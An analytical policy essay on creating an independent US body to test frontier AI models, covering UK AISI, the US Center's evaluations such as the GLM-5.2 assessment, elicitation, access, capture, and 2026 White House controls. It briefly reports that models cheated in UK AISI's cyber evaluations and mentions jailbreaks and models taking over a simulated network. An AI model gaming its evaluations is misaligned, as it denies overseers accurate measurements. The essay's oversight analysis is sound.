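# An independent US government body to monitor frontier AI capabilities by the end of 2028

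## What a capability monitor does and what would make it independent

An AI capability monitor is a public body that tests what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can do and tracks how the results change over time. Only a few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their own models before release and publish some of what they find. A monitor gives officials and the public test results from a source other than the developers. Britain has such a body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States has a smaller one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department (the Center), which changed its name in autumn 2026 and whose independence is in dispute. Whether an independent American monitor could be operating by the end of 2028 depends first on what the work involves and how much of it a developer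 can control, and then on money, law and politics.

The idea is older than either office. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats measurements to track changes. They wanted governments to do the core of the work in-house, partly to build up skilled public staff and partly to depend less on third parties. Otherwise, they predicted, the private sector would pay for measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests. Clark worked at Anthropic, so the warning came partly from inside the industry. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test what any customer could buy, and said they were not proposing privileged access to company systems. That part of the proposal now looks inadequate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could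 lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed, and testing products already on sale would not address that risk.

### One evaluation, from start to finish

The first step in a capability evaluation is to choose a worrying ability to test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists candidates including knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, psychological manipulation, and skill at AI research itself. UK AISI chose hacking for a test it published on December 1, 2026, which examined whether a model could take over a well-defended company network with no human help.

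The testers then build tasks that simulate real ones. One of UK AISI's tests, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional research company. UK AISI spent five months on it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has three separate groups of Windows systems, protective software on the machines, and no deliberately planted way in, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Each model began on a computer with a network connection but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research systems.

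The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Asking a plain question is rarely enough. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* sets out the usual methods: prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and using an agent scaffold, a program that feeds the model's results back to it so it can keep working. For Zero Energy, the testers also used versions of the models without the safeguards that block cyberattacks, and they allowed long runs. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two OpenAI models that succeeded, took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost $168.

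Scoring was simple here because a run either recovers the password or fails. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Longer tasks allow partial credit. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an earlier 32-step attack simulation, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Someone still has to check how a model got its score. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in Zero Energy a router error let the models start further inside the network than the testers intended.

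A score means little until the evaluator compares it with a threshold. OpenAI's published threshold for hacking rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to the second condition because the models received only the objective, but it falls short because the simulated network was small, no human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. Deciding whether a score of 12 out of 12 counts as "Critical" therefore takes judgment, and under OpenAI's framework the company also wrote the threshold. A government monitor has to decide whether to adopt such thresholds or set its own.

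The monitor's last step is to report its findings. UK AISI published its result with a long list of caveats and stressed that the runs showed the models' minimum capabilities, not their limits. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

### How weak elicitation makes a model look safe

Suppose a monitor has 50 hacking tasks and will warn the government if a model solves 20 of them. Every figure in the table is invented.

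| Set-up (same model throughout) | Tasks solved out of 50 | Against the threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot, which refuses most of the requests | 2 | Below |
| Safeguards off, one plain prompt, 2 million tokens per task | 6 | Below |
| Safeguards off, tools and scaffold, 50 million tokens | 17 | Below |
| The same, with ten attempts at each task | 29 | Above |

An official who saw only the second row would call the model safe by a wide margin. The last row is much higher because a model that solves a task on 15% of attempts has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. Whether that is the right way to count depends on the attacker, since nine noisy failures in a real network might alert the security team.

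The hypothetical gap is plausible. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In the measurements behind it, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, and about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million. A few months later, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect in working time. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could do hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, at 80% reliability. With 50 million, they could do tasks that take about 14 hours. The effect does not hold everywhere. On a healthcare benchmark, every model leveled off within its usual budget, and the gains seem largest where a model can check its own work. Still, *Frontier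 Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues convincingly that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation applies to only one test configuration.

A high score shows that a model has the ability, if nobody cheated, but a low score may show only that the tester ran out of budget, time or ideas. The Singapore Consensus says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The token budget also affects measured trends. AISI estimated in February 2026, using a cap of 2.5 million tokens, that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its later analysis of models from the past year found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. A monitor that reports how fast AI is advancing therefore has to publish the token budget with the score, and needs enough money to test at the larger budget. The average run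 at 50 million tokens cost only about $10, but a reliable estimate takes many tasks and many repeats.

### What the tester gets to see

The developer's cooperation limits how well a monitor can elicit a model's capabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth. Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the model. For a government body, the more practical question is which version of the model it gets, and when.

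A tester with access only to the public product cannot tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it, because the safeguards hide what the model could do without them. Query limits may also make the results statistically worthless. Any danger the tester finds is in a product that customers are already using.

Pre-release access lets the government test a model before the public can use it, but safeguards left on during testing can still hide what the model can do. The developer may also keep changing the model and release something different from what the government tested. Testing time is short as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

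Testers can see much more of a model's maximum capability when it has no safeguards, especially if they may also fine-tune it. Developers frequently give the Center models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These tests do not show how well the finished product's safeguards hold, which requires a separate test, and they cover only the models that companies choose to hand over.

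The remaining level of access covers the models a company uses in-house and may never sell, and the records of how it built them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside examiners need both, along with accounts of how the company divides its computing power, its governance records and interviews with staff, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. Without this access, a monitor cannot identify the most capable model in the country. The paper also judges that nobody can yet reach its highest level of assurance, at which examiners could rule out serious deception by the company, so some doubt remains even with this access.

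Developers have real reasons to limit testers' access. A tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or a list of working attacks on the model's safeguards, or could reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think that tests on the developer's own servers, limited accounts and audit trails can probably contain these risks.

### Four jobs that go by the name of oversight

A monitor measures and reports, and it does not need power over anyone. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, credits it with influence across the British government.

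A private auditor checks one company's claims and practices against a standard, as a financial auditor checks accounts. Brundage and colleagues favor this approach partly because it avoids relying on governments alone for expertise and speed. Its weakness is that the audited company usually pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models.

The Center also acts as a standard-setter, describing how others should do the testing. Its voluntary draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results.

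Only a regulator can compel a company to hand over documents, fine it or block its product. One agency can do several of these jobs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets binding standards. An AI monitor with no power to compel depends on goodwill for access, and Transformer notes that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to listen to the Center. A monitor that could block a release would get access, but its test scores would then be worth billions to the companies, giving them a strong reason to try to influence the results.

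### Capture, and independence from whom

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Because the state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidize, an industry gains a great deal by steering it. The article became the standard source on "regulatory capture", in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase. A later essay on ProMarket, a website about competition and regulation, praises the article but finds five core weaknesses in it, the first being that Stigler overclaims by saying "as a rule". If the essay is right, capture happens to some agencies and not others, and an agency's design may make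 a difference.

Funding is the most familiar way for companies to influence their overseer. An overseer that depends on fees the companies can withhold has a motive to please them. Money appropriated by Congress removes that motive, though companies can lobby Congress. A compulsory assessment on the industry falls between the two, because the companies fund the overseer but cannot refuse to pay.

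Independent staff are harder to find in this field than in most. Few engineers know how to draw out a frontier model's full capabilities, and many of those who do learned at the companies. The Center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI, which is as much a qualification as a risk to his independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, but a strict rule would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

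The third route, information, matters most for a monitor. Developers usually grant access through private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Without bribing or hiring anyone, a company can limit an assessment by delivering the model only five days before launch.

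A monitor that is independent of the companies may still be controlled by the president. According to Transformer, the White House removed the Center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His appointment might have raised concerns about the revolving door, the movement of staff between an overseer and the companies it oversees, but his dismissal raises concerns about political control. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at the Center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings could be softened for the industry's sake, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the Center prominence and money. Whether Congress may protect an agency head from dismissal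 is a constitutional question.

### Three tests for saying that the body exists

To count as an independent monitor by the end of 2028, a body must meet three conditions. It must be part of the government and have staff at work, so a licensed private auditor would not count, nor would a signed bill with no one hired. It must test frontier models itself, although it may buy help, as UK AISI did when the security company SpecterOps helped it build Zero Energy. It must not depend on developers for money, staff, access or permission to publish.

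The third test should be read as allowing staff who once worked for a developer, but not staff who are still on a developer's payroll or free to return to one the next week. The body can let a company correct factual errors, and can remove details that would help an attacker, and still be independent in what it publishes. Access is the strictest part, since a voluntary agreement fails it however generous the terms, because the company can end it. A president could still suppress the findings of a body that passed all three tests, which would be a serious defect even though developers had no part in it.

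As of December 2026, the Center passes the first two tests and fails the third. It has staff and tests models, but it does the testing by agreement with the companies and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. As of early November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. That same month, the leading companies' chief executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists continuous independent evaluation of frontier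 models among the leading proposals, with no consensus yet on which could become law.

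## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration created the Center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes its original job as leading federal work on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress never passed a law to establish the Center. The commerce secretary can therefore rename or redirect it without a vote, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice.

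Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*. Kelly left in February 2025 after about a year, a few weeks after NIST's own director left. Fortune (2025) noted that neither body had a permanent head at the time and that staff feared layoffs in the new administration's cost-cutting drive.

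In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the name of what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the renamed center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". But at a House hearing in the first half of 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who was drafting a bill to make the Center permanent, said it had kept "many of the same functions" across both administrations. Obernolte valued its model evaluations, which he thought regulators of particular industries would need. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also wanted to make the Center permanent, but told the committee that it should focus on standards, because that is what NIST is good at. If the Center followed Kratsios's advice closely, it would do little monitoring.

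The Center was renamed a second time after Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. By the end of that month NIST had retitled its general web page on AI to match, and by October the Center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, published on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, requires the small office both to test American companies' products and to represent their interests abroad. It is to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks,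 biological threats and chemical weapons. It is also to assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

### What the agreements let it see

Five developers now work with the Center. It tests unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and also tests models from Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The administration's AI Action Plan gave this cooperation a purpose that companies can easily accept. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, the Center is to help protect the private sector from security risks such as malicious hackers.

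The setup notes in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describe with unusual precision the access behind one published result. The Center sent prompts to the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services and read their answers. It used versions with the system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are filters around a model that block dangerous requests, and they are on in the public versions. The model-level safeguards, which are the refusals trained into the model itself, stayed on, so the scores may understate what the American models can do.

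For the Chinese models in the same assessment, the Center downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and ran them on its own cloud servers. This gave it more control over the Chinese models than the American ones, because the Chinese companies had released their weights publicly. It did not use that control to remove the models' trained refusals, so their scores are also minimum estimates of their capabilities. The Center's private testing may go further, since NIST said in May that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

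Outsiders have little evidence of what the private testing finds. Transformer observed that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by the Center. Either the Center found less, or it reported its findings through channels that the companies do not describe. The first explanation is consistent with the Center's smaller size.

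### A published evaluation: GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Z.ai called it the strongest open model for coding and placed it roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On July 17, the Center published a 21-page assessment of whether those claims were true, how the model compared with others in hacking, science and mathematics, and how easily someone could misuse it.

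The Center ran nine benchmarks, including several it had built. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. PortBench, which the Center keeps private, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and runs hidden tests on the result. SWE-Bench Verified uses 489 real problems from public software projects. The rest test science and competition mathematics. The table gives the scores as percentages.

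| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | not run | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
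| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The mathematics rows are nearly useless for ranking, because every model scores 95% or more. The software rows are more informative, with GLM-5.2 trailing Mythos Preview by 14 points on the public test and by 38 on the private one. Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, which probably explains part of the difference. The Center concluded that, on a software test that could not have leaked into GLM-5.2's training, the model was well below even Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models Z.ai had chosen for comparison. An official relying on Z.ai's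 announcement would have overestimated GLM-5.2, and a government tester exists partly to correct such errors.

To put models on one scale, the Center used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from the pattern of successes and failures, so models need not all have taken the same tests. On the Center's scale, a gap of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points stronger would solve it 76% of the time, and a model 400 points stronger would solve it 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It was therefore six months behind an American model of similar ability overall and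 four months behind in hacking.

The Center also tested how readily GLM-5.2 would help someone do harm. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get past refusals. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which were worded without malice. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though that test did not check whether the answers were right. The Center cautioned that someone who runs an open model like this one on their own machines can remove the refusals altogether.

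Some of the Center's checks are worth copying. To rule out errors in its own setup, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also disclosed that the mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a special prompt that Z.ai recommends, and that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets. The complaint in NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* that the Center had revealed little about how it evaluates models is unfair, at least for this assessment.

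The GLM-5.2 assessment is one of several the Center has published since it was renamed in 2025, most of them comparing Chinese models with American ones. The first, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek. That November, the Center found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models. An assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026.

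On July 23 the Center and UK AISI published a joint preliminary test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a week after the model's release. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4%, with a stated error of 0.9, in the Center's own July 17 assessment, so something in the setup had probably changed. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On the 32-step simulated company network that UK AISI had earlier used to test Mythos Preview, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

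### Money and staff

Published budget figures for the Center differ because some include a loan. Congress appropriates $10 million a year, and the Center has also borrowed $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 adds half the loan to the appropriation, but only the appropriation continues after the loan runs out. Comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. Transformer described the British budget as "almost six times" the Center's, based on $15 million, while the one-eighth ratio reported in November is based on $10 million. Both imply a British budget somewhere between $80 million and $90 million.

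Single runs of the hacking tests described earlier are cheap, so at that scale computing is less of a constraint than people and the months they need to build tests. If, for illustration, an engineer costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 engineers for a year and almost nothing else.

The Center's actual headcount is harder to establish. Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the Center, and that the Center was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety at the time. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentioned "departures" without names or numbers, so it is unclear how much of that talent remains.

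The Center uses partnerships to do more with its budget. The data company Scale AI has worked with it since February 2025, and in October 2026 Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale evaluated roughly 30 frontier models on it and found them about 50% accurate on average, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them, which makes the test useful to the government. But it was Scale that published the results, at a time when the Center was publishing nothing.

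### What happened in 2026

After the White House removed Collin Burns in April, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, became director. Fall resigned on July 20 after three months, and the administration gave no public reason. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for three weeks, also became the center's acting head. The department said it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but Raman was still acting head in early November.

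Meanwhile, the White House was restricting what the Center could say in public. In May, the Commerce Department took down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reported that White House officials had ordered the deletion while they finished an executive order on AI. In June, a week after Trump signed the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the Center to stop publishing model assessments until the administration had put the order into effect.

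The reasons were partly security and partly jurisdiction. Models that could carry out cyberattacks had alarmed officials, and Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the Center was already doing. A national security memo issued around the same time named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the Center. Gold Eagle, a White House program launched in July to coordinate reports of software flaws, also omitted it. The Center had tested Anthropic's models days before the June export controls, but the tests apparently had little effect on the decision.

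OpenAI sided with the Center. It discussed preserving the Center's power with officials, and in June it publicly called for the Center to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may have respected the work, since its head of global affairs praised the Center's sophisticated testing. It may also have been much more comfortable with a civilian office that cannot block a release than with security officials who might delay one. OpenAI's support does not show that the Center's findings were lenient, but a developer's enthusiasm for its own tester is a reason to look closely at the tester's access and powers.

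The halt did not take full effect at once, since the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments appeared in July. Perhaps officials cared mainly about American models, or about the Center's results on unreleased ones, and allowed tests of Chinese models. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In late November the news on the Center's home page still included the GLM-5.2 assessment, published four months earlier.

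### Should the testers be close to the president?

In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, described an informal reporting line from the Center to the White House. Its defenders hope it will bring the Center prominence and money. The events of June give their argument some support, because people close to the president made the important decisions about Anthropic's models, and the Center, a technical office several layers down in the Commerce Department, had little say. Even an independent monitor is of little use if its results don't reach anyone with power. In Britain, UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer counts such links among the reasons for UK AISI's influence.

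Critics fear that the Center's findings will be softened. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also says the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, to be decided in secret at the executive's discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Toh wants the government to explain its decisions in public. As a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation used to share its findings with outside researchers, which security agencies would be less likely to do.

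The critics have the stronger case on the evidence of 2026. Officials close to the president removed a director, ordered the deletion of an announcement and stopped the reports, and the annual appropriation is still $10 million. The defenders are right that influence requires access to decision-makers, but the Center could brief the White House every week and still publish on a fixed schedule. Because the reported arrangement is informal, staff have no written rule to point to if an official asks them to soften or withhold a result.

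### The Center against the three tests

The Center is a government body that tests models with its own staff, so it meets the first two conditions. But its position is weak because it has no statute or permanent head, and a third of this year's money is on loan.

Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if the largest companies run their own evaluations or hire outside firms. One role is to check developers' claims, as the Center did in its GLM-5.2 assessment when it compared a developer's claim with the results of a private test and found the claim too generous. The Center has not recently published a comparable assessment of an American model.

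The Center falls short on independence from developers only because its access to their models is voluntary. This is a narrower problem than the turmoil of 2026 suggests. Congress provides the Center's budget, and the officials who stopped its reports worked for the president, not for a developer. The administration could restore publication by lifting its own order, but no director of the Center can create a legal right to examine models.

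## The White House's voluntary arrangements of 2026

While White House officials were restricting what the Center could publish, they were also setting up their own ways to examine frontier models. By December these consisted of an executive order, a one-page agreement with six companies and a temporary task force. None rests on an act of Congress or is run by an independent body. Participation is formally voluntary, but in June the government forced one cooperating company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to limit a launch.

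### The order of June 2

The order originated with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April because it was so good at finding software flaws. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, also points to a change in personnel. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had led the deregulation of AI, left in March, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over the subject. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump postponed an early version of the order, saying he did not want to threaten the country's lead over China, and signed a slimmer one a few weeks later. Officials and companies had also negotiated how long the government could have a model before release. A draft allowed up to 90 days, the companies wanted 14, and they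 settled on 30, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to draw up classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's code-breaking and electronic spying agency, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. NIST, the Center's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

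The tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the arrangement. The order provides no new money and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer who thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under it. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

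Officials finished the detailed framework in August and classified it, so outsiders know it mostly through leaks to Axios, relayed in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). According to the leaks, the reviews cover closed models but not open ones, the models sit in secure environments, and the developer's own staff face limits on using them during the 30 days. Exempting open models is hard to justify on security grounds, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not say which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

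### Two releases, two kinds of pressure

Shortly after Trump signed the order, Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department put that model, Claude Fable 5, under export controls anyway, along with a more powerful version, Claude Mythos 5. Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a jailbreak of Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and the White House worried that China could get access, according to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a series of tense calls that day between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

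Export law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so Anthropic had to shut out foreign customers and its own foreign employees. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The European Union, which had just negotiated access to Mythos, lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

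The controls lasted 18 days. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a license for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

By then OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.6. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Lutnick personally pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get sign-off from other agencies even for that. OpenAI launched the limited preview on June 26 and told the public that the government had asked for it. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the government approved access "customer by customer" during the preview. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration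 had approved a broad launch. Nobody has reported a legal order requiring any of these steps.

In these accounts, the Commerce secretary and White House staff took the lead, and the NSA director hardly appears, although the order had made the director the judge. The procedure also differed by company, with Anthropic receiving a formal order under export law and OpenAI receiving requests.

### "Presidential regulation"

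The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this way of governing "presidential regulation". *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that they describe it as less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule, and adds that informal negotiations ended both of the June restrictions. The instability is the easiest to confirm. On June 2 the president disclaimed any licensing of models, on June 12 Anthropic needed a license, and on June 30 it did not. The lack of transparency is just as clear, because the framework is classified.

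Critics on both sides of politics saw the program as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agreed, and argued that Anthropic's treatment was an implicit threat to every other developer. Executives at the leading companies told Politico that the improvised system was worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

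Anthropic had handed over its model before release, so its case shows that cooperation gave no protection, rather than that the government punished a company for refusing to cooperate. That gives other companies little encouragement to volunteer. Earlier in the year the Department of War had also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American company, and the two were still fighting in court. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the controls were a response to the jailbreak and how much to this dispute. A published finding from a body with no stake in the dispute would have done much to settle the question.

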